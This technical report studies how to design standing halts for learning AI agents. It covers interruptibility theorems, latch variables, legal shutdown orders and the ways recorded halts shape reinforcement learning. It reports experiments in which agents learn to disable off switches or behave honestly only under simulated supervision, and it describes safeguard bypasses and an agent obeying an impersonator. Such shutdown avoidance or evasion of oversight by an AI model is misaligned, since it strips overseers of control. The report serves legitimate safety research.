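Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about an idealised, uncomputable agent depends even more heavily on the agent having time free from interruption. This agent keeps a numbered list of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. It acts on the first one that fits what it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for log t steps at a time. Without exploration, it might settle on a wrong environment whose predictions never happen to fail.

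To rule out a wrong environment, the agent may have to follow one particular sequence of actions for τ steps without interruption. τ depends on the size of the loss the error causes and on how strongly the agent discounts the future. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 10. If the wrong environment then leads to a loss of 0.2, the formula in the proof gives a τ of 44.

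The theorem uses θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). If somebody holds the button down around step one million, the chance that the agent is free for 44 steps in a row is about 10 to the power −50. The proof is still valid because such stretches occur infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong had to make the agent explore more often for θ to rise even this quickly. With the original exploration rate, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log(t)), which they call "unsatisfyingly slow". The result also meets only the weaker version of the definition, in which the average gap goes to zero.

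If θ were 1 during a halt that never ended, the agent would never be free again. It could keep any wrong belief about its environment that it held when the halt began.

### Policies that have finished learning

None of this applies to an agent that already has the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove in one line that the optimal policy for a given environment is safely interruptible for every θ, every initiation function and every interruption policy. If π is already π^µ, the two values in the definition are the same at every step, so their difference is 0 regardless of any interruptions. An operator can set θ to 1, halt such an agent for ten years and release it, and it will act exactly as it would have before the halt.

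In many practical cases, a manufacturer can train a robot to a high standard, freeze its policy and only then install the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong describe this approach, but they consider the problem harder when an agent never stops learning because its surroundings keep changing, since people then need to interrupt it while it learns.

A frozen policy that is good but not optimal does not meet the definition, because the gap between it and the best policy never closes. Interruptions do not cause this gap. If the policy depends only on the current state, no halt can change what the agent would do in any given state, and an engineer may reasonably be satisfied with that. A changed environment is a more serious problem. The theorem covers a single fixed environment, but a warehouse may have new shelves and routes after a halt of several months. The policy that was best in March may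 be a poor one in September, and an agent that no longer learns cannot improve it. Long halts are therefore mainly a problem for agents that keep learning after deployment.

### How fast θ can rise

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the interruption probability could grow to 1 faster "and still keep some convergence guarantees". El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that in practice it could, because the slow schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, which they say should not happen in real applications.

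The lower bound supports the designers. Its first form contains the factor 1 − θ·I(s), which is at least 0.95 even when θ is 1, provided I(s) never exceeds 0.05. The agent then has plenty of free steps, and they do not need θ.

Some improvement is possible even in the worst case. If exploration falls only as c/log n(s), then θ can rise as 1 − c′/n(s), because the sum of 1/(n·log n) is still infinite. With c′ = 1 and the button always down, an agent would be free on about 14 of its first million visits to a state, compared with about 2,000 under the square-root schedule. But it would act at random much more often when nobody was interrupting it.

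No schedule of independent draws can both stop the agent for good and let it keep exploring while the button is held. The agent stops for good from some point on only if the chances of a gap, 1 − θ, add up to a finite number, and it keeps exploring only if they add up to infinity. The only exception is an interruption policy that itself tries every action in every state, and an agent doing that has hardly been halted. During a standing halt, I is 1 at every step until release, so the case that El Mhamdi and colleagues expect to be rare in practice is the normal one.

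## What a standing halt is and who may lift it

The learning proofs apply to a halted agent again only after somebody releases it, but they don't specify who does so or what happens at that moment. Designers of a standing halt must decide what keeps the agent stopped after the person who ordered the halt has left, who may release the agent, and whether release alone restarts it.

A standing halt stays in force without anyone renewing it, and only an order from the principal can end it, even if the danger has passed. This definition leaves open whether lifting the halt restarts the work at once or only allows someone to restart it.

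### Stop buttons and padlocks

Safety rules for machinery give the clearest existing answers. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* explains that most machines in the European Union must have at least one emergency stop device, such as a mushroom-shaped push button. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, which covers an earlier version of the EU rules, describes how the device must work. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop order must remain in force until someone specifically overrides it. Engaging the button must always trigger a stop, and disengaging it must not restart the machine.

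Suppose a worker on a packaging line sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the belt and hits the emergency stop button, which stays down when he lets go. The colleague pulls her sleeve free, but the belt still doesn't move. Even after somebody releases the button, the belt stays still until somebody presses the start control. If the stop had depended only on whether the machine detected a trapped sleeve, the belt would have started again with her hand next to it.

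Anyone who can reach an ordinary emergency button can release it. US rules on servicing machines are stricter. The regulation *29 CFR 1910.147* defines lockout as fixing a device, typically a padlock, to the switch or valve that cuts off a machine's energy, so that nobody can run the machine until the device is removed. OSHA (2019), the US workplace safety agency, applies the regulation to servicing during normal production only in certain cases, such as when a worker has to remove or bypass a guard.

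The worker who put the padlock on must normally take it off. Before that, somebody has to inspect the machine and check that everyone is clear of it. According to J. J. Keller's *Removal of lockout/tagout devices*, a guide for employers, after the locks are removed and before the energy is restored, the employer must make sure that the people who work with or near the machine know the locks are off. If the worker cannot remove the lock, another person may do so under direction.

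This arrangement lets the person whom an early restart would hurt decide when to release the machine. A production manager who loses money while the machine is stopped cannot restart it on the grounds that the repair has taken long enough. Without the exception, a worker who fell ill could leave a machine locked indefinitely.

### A variable that stays set

A single stored variable, H, can supply the memory that a standing halt needs. It is 1 during the halt and 0 otherwise. It changes from one step to the next by the rule

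H_{t+1} = max( s_t , H_t · (1 − r_t) )

Here s_t is 1 if a valid stop order arrives during step t, and r_t is 1 if a release order arrives and a check confirms that it comes from the principal. Each is 0 otherwise.

H keeps its value for as long as no order arrives. If a stop and a release arrive together, the stop takes effect. A forged release order leaves r at 0, as does a message from the agent reporting that the danger has passed. Engineers call a device that behaves like this a latch. For a button that springs back, the rule would be H_{t+1} = s_t.

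Separating release from resumption takes a second variable. Let W be 1 while the agent is at work, and let g_t be 1 if an authorised start order arrives during step t. Then

W_{t+1} = (1 − H_{t+1}) · max( W_t , (1 − H_t) · g_t )

The first factor keeps W at 0 throughout a halt. The factor (1 − H_t) cancels any start order that arrives during the halt, so nobody can queue one to take effect on release. The table shows an agent going through one halt.

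| Step | Order that arrives | H during the step | W during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | start | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | release | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | start | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 |

The start order at step 3 has no effect. In steps 5 and 6, the halt is over but the agent hasn't resumed work. A designer who wants the agent to resume work as soon as the halt is lifted can set W = 1 − H instead.

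Air safety regulators have treated release and resumption as separate steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, but each aircraft still had to receive a list of corrections before it could fly. The order had set no date for the fleet's return, which depended on fixing the fault rather than on completing the accident investigation.

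The owners of a halted artificial agent can bring it up to date before it restarts. A warehouse robot halted in March may still have its March delivery list, and someone can cancel those deliveries before it moves.

### Who may stop and who may release

The people who may order a halt need not be the people who may lift it. Anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency button, but normally only one worker may remove a given padlock that keeps a machine off. This difference makes sense when a mistaken stop only reduces production but someone could lose a hand if the halt is lifted by mistake.

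It makes less sense when stopping is dangerous. Perez explains that operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set sequence, because an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Stop orders then need to come from people who know that sequence.

Perez argues that AI agents should authenticate stop commands too, because otherwise anyone who can imitate an authorised person could take control of the agent. In one incident he cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The case strongly supports authentication, but the worst damage came from the deletion and the transfer. If the stranger had only been able to halt the agent, the owner could have lifted the halt.

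Perez makes an exception for agents that control physical equipment. His example is a child alone with an overheating oven that an agent controls. The child has no account and does not understand the system, so Perez proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. This fits the latch well because many people can set H in an emergency, but only the principal can clear it.

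Perez also wants authentication to work independently of the agent. Otherwise, the agent would judge whether an order to stop it was valid. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to release orders, since a halted agent that checks its own release order could lift its own halt.

### Two places to keep the halt

Designers can put H inside the initiation function, I, or in the agent's environment.

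In the first arrangement, I equals H, and θ stays at 1 throughout the halt. The halt is then an override, so H affects only which action the agent takes. For example, a parcel that the robot has already put on a conveyor still travels to the end.

In the second arrangement, the halt is an interruption but not an override. It changes what the agent's actions do. The owners might cut the power to a robot's motors or revoke the passwords and digital keys that let a software agent use its accounts. The probability P(s′ | s, a, H) that action a in state s leads to state s′ therefore depends on H, whereas in the first arrangement it is the same for both values of H.

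The distinction can be subtle in software. Perez points out that a language model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the email. If that program discards the request and records "do nothing" as the action, it has overridden the agent. If it forwards the request to an email service that has cancelled the account, the agent has acted and been refused. No email goes out in either case, but a learning agent's experience differs between the two, so it may learn different values.

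If the halt is part of the program, anyone who can change the program might be able to clear H, including an intruder or an agent that can edit its own files. Perez describes malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017, only because it accidentally shut the plant down. He concludes that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

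Moving the halt into the environment helps with this, but such a halt can still fail if it depends on something that runs out. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it stayed stopped only while a running locomotive kept its air brakes under pressure. Firefighters shut down the locomotive while dealing with a fire in it. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died in the derailment and explosions.

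Process engineers often avoid this problem by designing the plant to move towards its safe state when it loses power or signal. The equivalent for an AI agent is a program that treats H as 1 whenever it cannot read the stored value.

### Halts at several places

Modern AI agents depend on equipment and services that belong to different firms. Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools and other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. None is sufficient alone. An agent that loses one tool may find another, and somebody can restart its program on a different server. Cutting the power may destroy the logs needed to find out what happened, and a halt at any of the six places cannot recall messages the agent has already sent.

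How halts combine depends on how the agent's parts work together. Suppose an agent needs both its model and its program to start any new work, and each has its own halt variable, H₁ and H₂. Halting either one stops the agent from starting new work, so H = max(H₁, H₂), and the agent can resume only when both halts are clear. Similarly, when several workers each put a padlock on a machine's main switch, the machine stays off until all the padlocks are removed.

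If the agent can run on either of two servers, halting only one does not stop it, so H = min(H₁, H₂). Both operators must act to stop the agent, and either can release it alone. A principal who wants sole power of release must control the halt on every server the agent could use. Otherwise the agent, or somebody who profits from its work, needs to persuade only the most lenient operator.

### What AI law requires before work resumes

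Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and three of those provide a way to stop an AI system that is already running. He found none that fully explains when operation may resume.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the language of machine safety. Under Article 14(4)(e), human overseers of a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The clause does not specify whether the halt continues after the overseer releases the button or who may end it, and the EU's rules for conveyor belts are more exact on both points.

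Other articles imply a test for returning to service. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents certain risks. National authorities can require a firm to bring a system into compliance with the Act or, if the system already complies but is still dangerous, to remove the danger. A firm could reasonably take either result as grounds for resuming. But Perez notes that no instrument he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

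South Korea allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. If one agency head requests a shutdown and another considers the danger over, the provision does not specify whose view prevails. Vietnam's law provides for "temporary suspension" after a serious incident. The phrase implies that the suspension will end, but the provision does not specify who may end it.

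The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident of a kind defined in the bill. Developers would have to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that it could be restarted later. A developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court could review the order.

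The bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resumption, so the order is close to a standing halt that the Secretary or a court can lift. The procedure is more useful to a firm that thinks the order was wrong from the start than to one that accepts the order, fixes the fault and then wants to know what it has to prove.

A court's decision may not settle the matter either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court blocked the US government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the first ruling applied only to the original order. In terms of the latch, the court had cleared H, but the government could still set it again.

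California's PAUSE Act, which legislators did not enact, came much closer to a full definition because it specified what would trigger a halt, what would keep it in force and who could end it. If a user of a companion chatbot gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. Perez criticises this choice of moderator because the person would have been an employee or agent of the operator.

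### If nobody does anything

Perez proposes that an emergency order to halt an AI agent should state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they hold. It should also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the halt is necessary. A precedent is US air pollution law, which limits the regulator's emergency orders to sixty days.

An expiry date protects a firm from an authority that forgets about its order or has no good reason to continue it. But an order that lapses when nobody acts is not a standing halt. The danger may be as great on the last day as on the first, and anyone who wants the agent back at work need only wait or delay the renewal.

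Some researchers have proposed the opposite default for AI hardware, in which processors keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator renews their authorisation. A similar rule applied on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898. A driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop, then proceed with caution. If no further signal came, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

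If the legal order is separate from the halt in the machine, an official's missed deadline cannot restart an agent by itself, and an official cannot keep a firm's agent out of service through inaction. When the order expires, the firm regains the right to release its agent, but H stays at 1 until somebody at the firm clears it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of approved organisations had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

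Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

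Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the method, and the government validated it. Access returned in stages, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. According to Perez, no statute required any of these steps. The order remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government had committed to conditions for release or worked them out with the company along the way.

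There were in effect two halts. The government's order kept foreign users out, and only the government could lift it. Anthropic's withdrawal kept everyone else out, and the company could have ended that part earlier if it had found a way to tell foreign users from the rest. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic still had to redeploy the models.

The condition for restoring Fable 5 was narrow. A filter that blocks one known method is fairly easy to test, but passing the test gives little assurance about methods that nobody has found yet. The condition for the 737 MAX was broader. It needed new software, new pilot training and recertification, and was out of service for twenty months, compared with less than three weeks for Fable 5.

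Anthropic had a commercial interest in the models' return and built the fix that secured it. The government's validation was the check on that interest. Fable 5 did not seek its own release in the dispute, so the case is evidence of how a company and a government handle a conditional release, not of how a halted agent would behave.

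## How a halted period enters the agent's learning

What an agent learns about halts depends on what its program records while the agent is stopped. The program can enter the same hour-long halt in the agent's table as a brief delay or a heavy loss, or leave it out. By the end of 2017, researchers had described five ways of treating halted time, mostly with tests on small grids and simulated robots.

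### One step's delay, however long the halt

Take a robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it works at a bench. With γ at 0.9, its place at the bench is worth 10. An operator halts it with an override, and the interruption policy is to stand still. Every halted step then adds the same record: the robot was at the bench, stood still, earned 0 and was still at the bench. Q-learning moves the entry for standing still towards

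0 + 0.9 × max Q(bench, a′) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

The rule calculates values as if the robot will choose freely at the next step and go back to work. Every halted step gives the same result, so the entry for working stays at 10 and routes that lead to the bench keep their value. The halt ends when a release order sets I to 0, but the calculation does not include the time until then.

Now suppose the operator halts the robot by cutting the power to its motors, so the halt is part of the environment. The robot tries to work and nothing happens. If it can observe that the power is off and how many steps remain in the halt, Q-learning learns the discounted value of resuming work after that many steps.

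| Length of halt in steps | Learned value of a halted step, override | Learned value at the start of the halt, power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.0003 |

The learner attributes this loss to whatever came before the halt. If crossing a yellow line always causes a twenty-step power cut, the robot will learn to take any unrewarded detour shorter than twenty steps. With an override instead of a power cut, it will keep crossing the line.

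If the robot can't observe the power cut, it learns only that working sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes gives none. With the power off half the time, its estimate of the value of working settles at 5, whether the operator makes a few long cuts or many short ones.

Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa learns to account for the reward it loses when it is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. An agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, a discounted total of 1.8. It can also move to a place where it gets 1 per step, but an operator may force it to take an action there that gives no reward. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Q-learning learns to move, while Sarsa learns to stay.

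Designers can lose Q-learning's protection by accident. Suppose they let the robot observe the halt variable H and keep θ at 1 throughout each halt. The table then has separate entries for "at the bench, halted", a state in which the robot never makes a free choice. Only the entry for standing still changes there, while the others keep their starting value. If that value is 0, the max in the update rule is the entry for standing still, which falls as halts get longer. Q-learning then learns all the reward lost to the halt, although the halt is an override. To avoid this, designers can give the table a single set of entries for the bench, halted or not. The earlier conditions for keeping θ at 1 throughout a halt assume such a table.

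### A halt that lasts until the episode ends

Among the early experiments, the off-switch grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* comes closest to a standing halt. An agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal with a reward of 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor where people work, which contains an interruption tile. When the agent enters this tile, a halt begins with 50% probability. The agent then stays there, still losing 1 point per step, until the 100-step episode ends. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption, but the button is out of the way.

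Nobody ever releases the agent. The episode runs out, and the environment puts everything back to the start.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if no halt occurs, while the route via the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. A halted episode earns −100. The direct route therefore earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, so an agent that takes halts into account gains 67 per episode by disabling them.

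*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two learning programs that use neural networks in place of a table. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, walked straight through the corridor without disabling the halts, as the 2016 theory predicts. Each program trained for a million steps from 20 random starts, and the published results leave out the worst quarter of the runs.

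A2C looks only 4 points worse than Rainbow on the paper's safety score, because the score counts only episodes without an interruption, where pressing the button merely wastes four steps. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this score is an imperfect measure of safe interruptibility. An agent that knew in advance whether a halt was coming could press the button only in the episodes that the score leaves out.

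The grid is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in its tests for language model agents. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent reads a description of the layout and of what its actions do, with no mention of safety. There too, the tile freezes the agent within a single episode, so the test involves no decision to release it.

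### Which action goes into the record

Rainbow's result depended on which action it learned from. On the interruption tile, the agent would choose "left", towards the goal, and the interruption mechanism would replace this with "up", which kept the agent where it was. The researchers had to change their program slightly so that it learned from "up", the action the agent carried out.

If the program had stored "left" instead, with the same warehouse and the same halt, the record would have contained more than ninety failed attempts to go left from each halted episode and one success from each free episode. The learner would have estimated that "left" works on roughly one attempt in a hundred, and the button would have become very attractive.

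Langlois and Everitt conclude that designers can often choose whether to treat an intervention as a change to the agent's action or as something the environment does. Neither choice is always right. In another test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a flask of whisky gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes most of its later moves random, so it struggles to reach a reward of 50. An agent should learn from this kind of interference, but a learner that ignores a supervisor's overrides will also ignore the whisky's effect if the program records both in the same way.

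Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on simplified versions of these tests and on one of their own. In their own test, an agent picks a simulated task or a real one, and it can exploit a flaw in either for extra reward. If it picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which reduces its reward by 3 and ends the episode.

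| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets stopped |
| Sarsa, using the agent's own choice of next action | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Yes | No | Picks the simulated task, where nobody intervenes |
| Evolution strategies, which search for whole policies that earn more | Yes | No | Exploits the flaw in the real task but behaves honestly in simulation |

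The two versions of Sarsa behave differently because their updates use different next actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed such differences to whether learning is off-policy or on-policy, but both versions are on-policy.

The last column also shows a drawback of safe interruptibility. The supervisor keeps stopping the Q-learning agent, but the agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw, because the penalty changes the entry for "abort" and not the entry for exploiting the flaw. Langlois and Everitt still consider this arguably the best outcome, since it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Similarly, halting a robot for bad behaviour will not by itself correct the behaviour, so somebody has to change the reward or the policy before releasing the robot.

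### Cut-offs that are not endings

Researchers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and restart it elsewhere so that the agent meets a variety of situations. The learning program must then assign a value to the last step before the cut-off. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to do this. The value is only that step's reward, r, if the program treats the cut-off as final, and r + γV(s′) if it treats the task as continuing, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. Using an estimate of later reward this way is called bootstrapping.

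For the robot at the bench, the last working step before a halt is worth 1 if the program treats the halt as final. With bootstrapping it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as any other working step.

Pardo and colleagues show the effect on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and every episode stops after three steps. Q-learning learned to head for the nearest goal when it treated the time limit as final. When it bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere on the grid, although no episode was long enough for the agent to cross the grid.

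The formula for the learned values explains why. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49 whether the learner treats time limits as final or bootstraps from them. If it treats them as final, a third of the moves from cells further away appear to bring no further reward, so a cell two steps from the goal is worth about 31 and a cell three steps away about 20. With bootstrapping, these cells are worth about 48 and 46. A learner that mistakes interruptions for endings therefore undervalues distant rewards, even where nothing about the place causes the interruptions.

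According to Pardo and colleagues, the method applies to time limits and whenever else something other than the environment ends an episode early. A principal's halt fits this description if the designers regard it as external to the task, as Orseau and Armstrong do. The program can close the record when the halt begins, use the estimated value of the last state, and open a new record on release. It stores no transition from the old state to the new one, so the agent learns nothing from being wheeled to another room during the halt, and the length of the halt has no effect on its learning.

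This also answers an objection that Riedl and Harrison raise against simply switching off learning when someone presses the stop button. They point out that if switching off learning amounts to ending the trial, the agent collects less reward in that trial and can learn to prevent the press. With bootstrapping, the estimate makes up for the reward the agent did not collect.

An agent that expects a halt and treats it as final can also learn to do harmful things just before it, because it ignores any penalties that would come later. Pardo and colleagues describe a task in which the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, for a reward of 1 followed by −1 on every later step. With γ at 0.9 and no time limit, jumping is worth 1 − 9 = −8. But an agent that knows the time limit and treats it as final learns to jump on the last step, when the penalties no longer count. In a related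 test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because it gained distance and never had to land. A warehouse robot that expects a halt at 2:00 and treats it as final could likewise drop a crate at 1:59.

Bootstrapping worked well for tasks without a natural end. The one-legged robot, trained with it in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, especially for simulated bodies that often reach the time limit. It noted that researchers often overlook the choice of whether to bootstrap or leave it undocumented.

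The weak point is the estimate. If a safety system always halts the robot at the edge of a loading dock, the robot never experiences what follows a free choice there, so the program will bootstrap from an estimate that experience has never corrected.

### Deleting the halted steps

Designers can also discard the halted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose this for groups of agents, where an override on one agent can change what another learns.

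In one example, Adam rides in a self-driving car on a narrow road, and Bob rides in a second car behind him. Each car earns reward for getting along quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam's braking slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by following too closely, since the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake, but he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

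An override leaves the environment unchanged only for the agent being overridden. Bob's car was never interrupted, but Adam's car is part of its environment, and the interruptions change how Adam's car behaves. Giving each car a learning rule that is safely interruptible on its own therefore doesn't solve the problem.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. An operator keeps trying to force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent's own estimates also favor 1, and it explores with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). If ε is 0.1, this probability is 5% without interruptions and 0.05% when θ is 0.99. So what the first agent learns about playing 0 depends on how often the operator interrupts the second agent.

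The problem disappears if every agent can see what all the others did and learns values for combinations of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, so training takes much more computation. For agents that learn only about their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal after each step that shows whether the operator interrupted any agent. If so, all the agents delete that step before updating their tables. Bob's car would then learn only from steps on which Adam's car drove itself.

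While the button is in the PUSHED position, the agents delete each step on which an interruption takes effect. If the random draw interrupts none of them, they act freely and keep the step. Once somebody releases the button, they keep every step again.

Deleting interrupted histories causes bias only under certain conditions, so Orseau and Armstrong's warning against it does not necessarily rule this out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two actions, a and b. Without interruptions, a is worth γ/3 and b is worth γ/2, so b is better. The example then adds an interruption whenever the agent enters a particular state, and the program deletes the whole episode.

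This can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose action a leads to a reward of 1 one time in three and otherwise to the state with the interruption, while action b leads to the reward half the time and never to that state. After the deletions, only the successes of a remain in the record, so a looks worth γ, twice as much as b.

El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because their interruptions take effect before the environment responds. For a given state and action, an interruption is as likely before a good outcome as before a bad one, so deleting interrupted steps removes both in the same proportion. They show that the proof fails if the interruption depends on the outcome. If a program deletes every step that ends in a certain state, the learner will conclude that it can never reach that state.

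Suppose a crate slips from a robot's grip and an operator immediately halts the robot. The program should keep the step on which the crate slipped and delete only the steps after it. If it deletes that step too, the robot never learns that its grip was poor.

For long halts, deletion has a practical advantage. Many programs that use neural networks learn from a store of recent experience. Rainbow's store in *AI Safety Gridworlds* held the latest 10,000 steps. A halted robot that records one step per second would fill such a store in under three hours, and would then have only records of standing still to learn from. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a related problem, in which a network fits too closely to states where interruptions have pushed the agent. They suggest drawing more often on experience from long stretches without an interruption.

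### Carrying on in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison's method keeps the agent working in a simulated copy of its world while a human moves the real body. In their grid-world test, a Q-learning agent earns 10 for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. An interruption takes the agent away from the blue cell and lasts until the simulated person steps off the red cell that contains the stop button. The agent can permanently disable the button by going to the red cell and taking a special action.

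| When and how the human uses the button | Score in a trial of 1,000 steps | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with simulation and a return in two phases | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with simulation and an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

A step outside the blue cell earns 11 points less than a step in it, so the top score of 9,967 reflects three steps spent walking there. Disabling the button takes only two more steps, which would lower the score by 22 points. The agent in the second row loses more than 4,000 points to interruptions but does not avoid them, because it has stopped learning.

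The third row seems to contradict the theorem that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The result would be surprising if the table stored the remote control's moves as the agent's own actions, since each forced step would then count as a short delay. But it would be expected if the forced moves were recorded as things that happened to the agent, like "left" on the interruption tile.

In the fourth row, the score of 9,967 includes reward that the agent earned only in the simulation. Its real body spent 263 steps under remote control or walking back. Subtracting 11 points for each of those steps leaves about 7,070 points for the work it actually did. The owner still loses the same amount of work to the halt, but the loss no longer appears in the agent's record.

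The return needs two phases because the agent can also learn from the end of a halt. If the agent regains its real body as soon as the person steps off the button, it is away from the blue cell and loses reward on the way back, as the fifth row shows. That loss wasn't enough to make the agent disable the button in that case. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button one cell and set the reward outside the blue cell to 0, the agent disabled the button every time. When the frozen duplicate walked the body back first, the agent left the button alone even in the changed grid.

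Riedl and Harrison did not prove that their method always works, and they list several conditions for it. The simulation has to match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to seek it. The frozen policy must already be good enough to bring the agent back. The agent must also be unable to inspect or change the circuits and code that switch it between simulation and reality.

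A long halt makes these conditions harder to meet. After half a year, the simulated warehouse may still have the old shelves, and the agent will have spent the time learning to work around them. The simulation can end only after the frozen duplicate reaches the place where the agent earned its highest reward. If the owners have since removed that place, the duplicate may look for it indefinitely.

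### If release never comes

With an override and Q-learning, a permanent halt does not change the robot's estimates. The estimated value of standing still remains at 9 because Q-learning calculates it as if work will resume at the next step. Ordinary Sarsa instead calculates this value from the further standing still that follows, so each full correction multiplies it by 0.9 and it approaches 0.

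If the halt is in the environment, the halted state becomes an absorbing state with no reward, so its value is 0. The halted robot can't use this knowledge, but other robots may be able to. If a fleet shares one table, or if engineers train the next robot on the old one's records, the other robots can learn from a single permanent halt to avoid whatever led to it. The same effect occurs within one agent in the off-switch grid. A halted agent there stays halted until the episode ends, but it gets another chance to press the button in the next episode.

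With time limits, a program that treats a halt as final correctly records that no further reward will come if nobody ever releases the robot, but this gives the learner a reason to avoid halts. Bootstrapping avoids that problem by recording future reward that the robot will never receive. Safe interruptibility requires the learner to value the work as if the interruption had not happened, so a learner with this property will be wrong about how much reward a permanent halt takes away.

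Deleting halted steps is harmless for a single agent, whose table stays as it was. In a group, the rule of El Mhamdi and colleagues deletes every step on which the operator interrupted any agent. If the operator interrupted each of a hundred agents independently on 1% of steps, only about 37% of steps would remain. A continuous standing halt of one agent would stop all the others from learning for as long as it lasted, even if they went on working. For the others to keep learning, the designers would have to take a permanently halted agent out of the group and let the others treat it as an obstacle.

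In the simulation, the agent would go on working and collecting reward with no sign that anything had happened. Its owners would have to keep the simulation running for as long as the halt lasted. If they switched it off to save money, they would again have to decide how to record the end.

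## What a halted agent stands to gain from being released

If a halt reduces an agent's reward, the agent gains by avoiding the halt and, once halted, by ending it sooner. A small model can quantify both gains. The model is original to this report, though its parts are standard in reinforcement learning.

### The price of a halt

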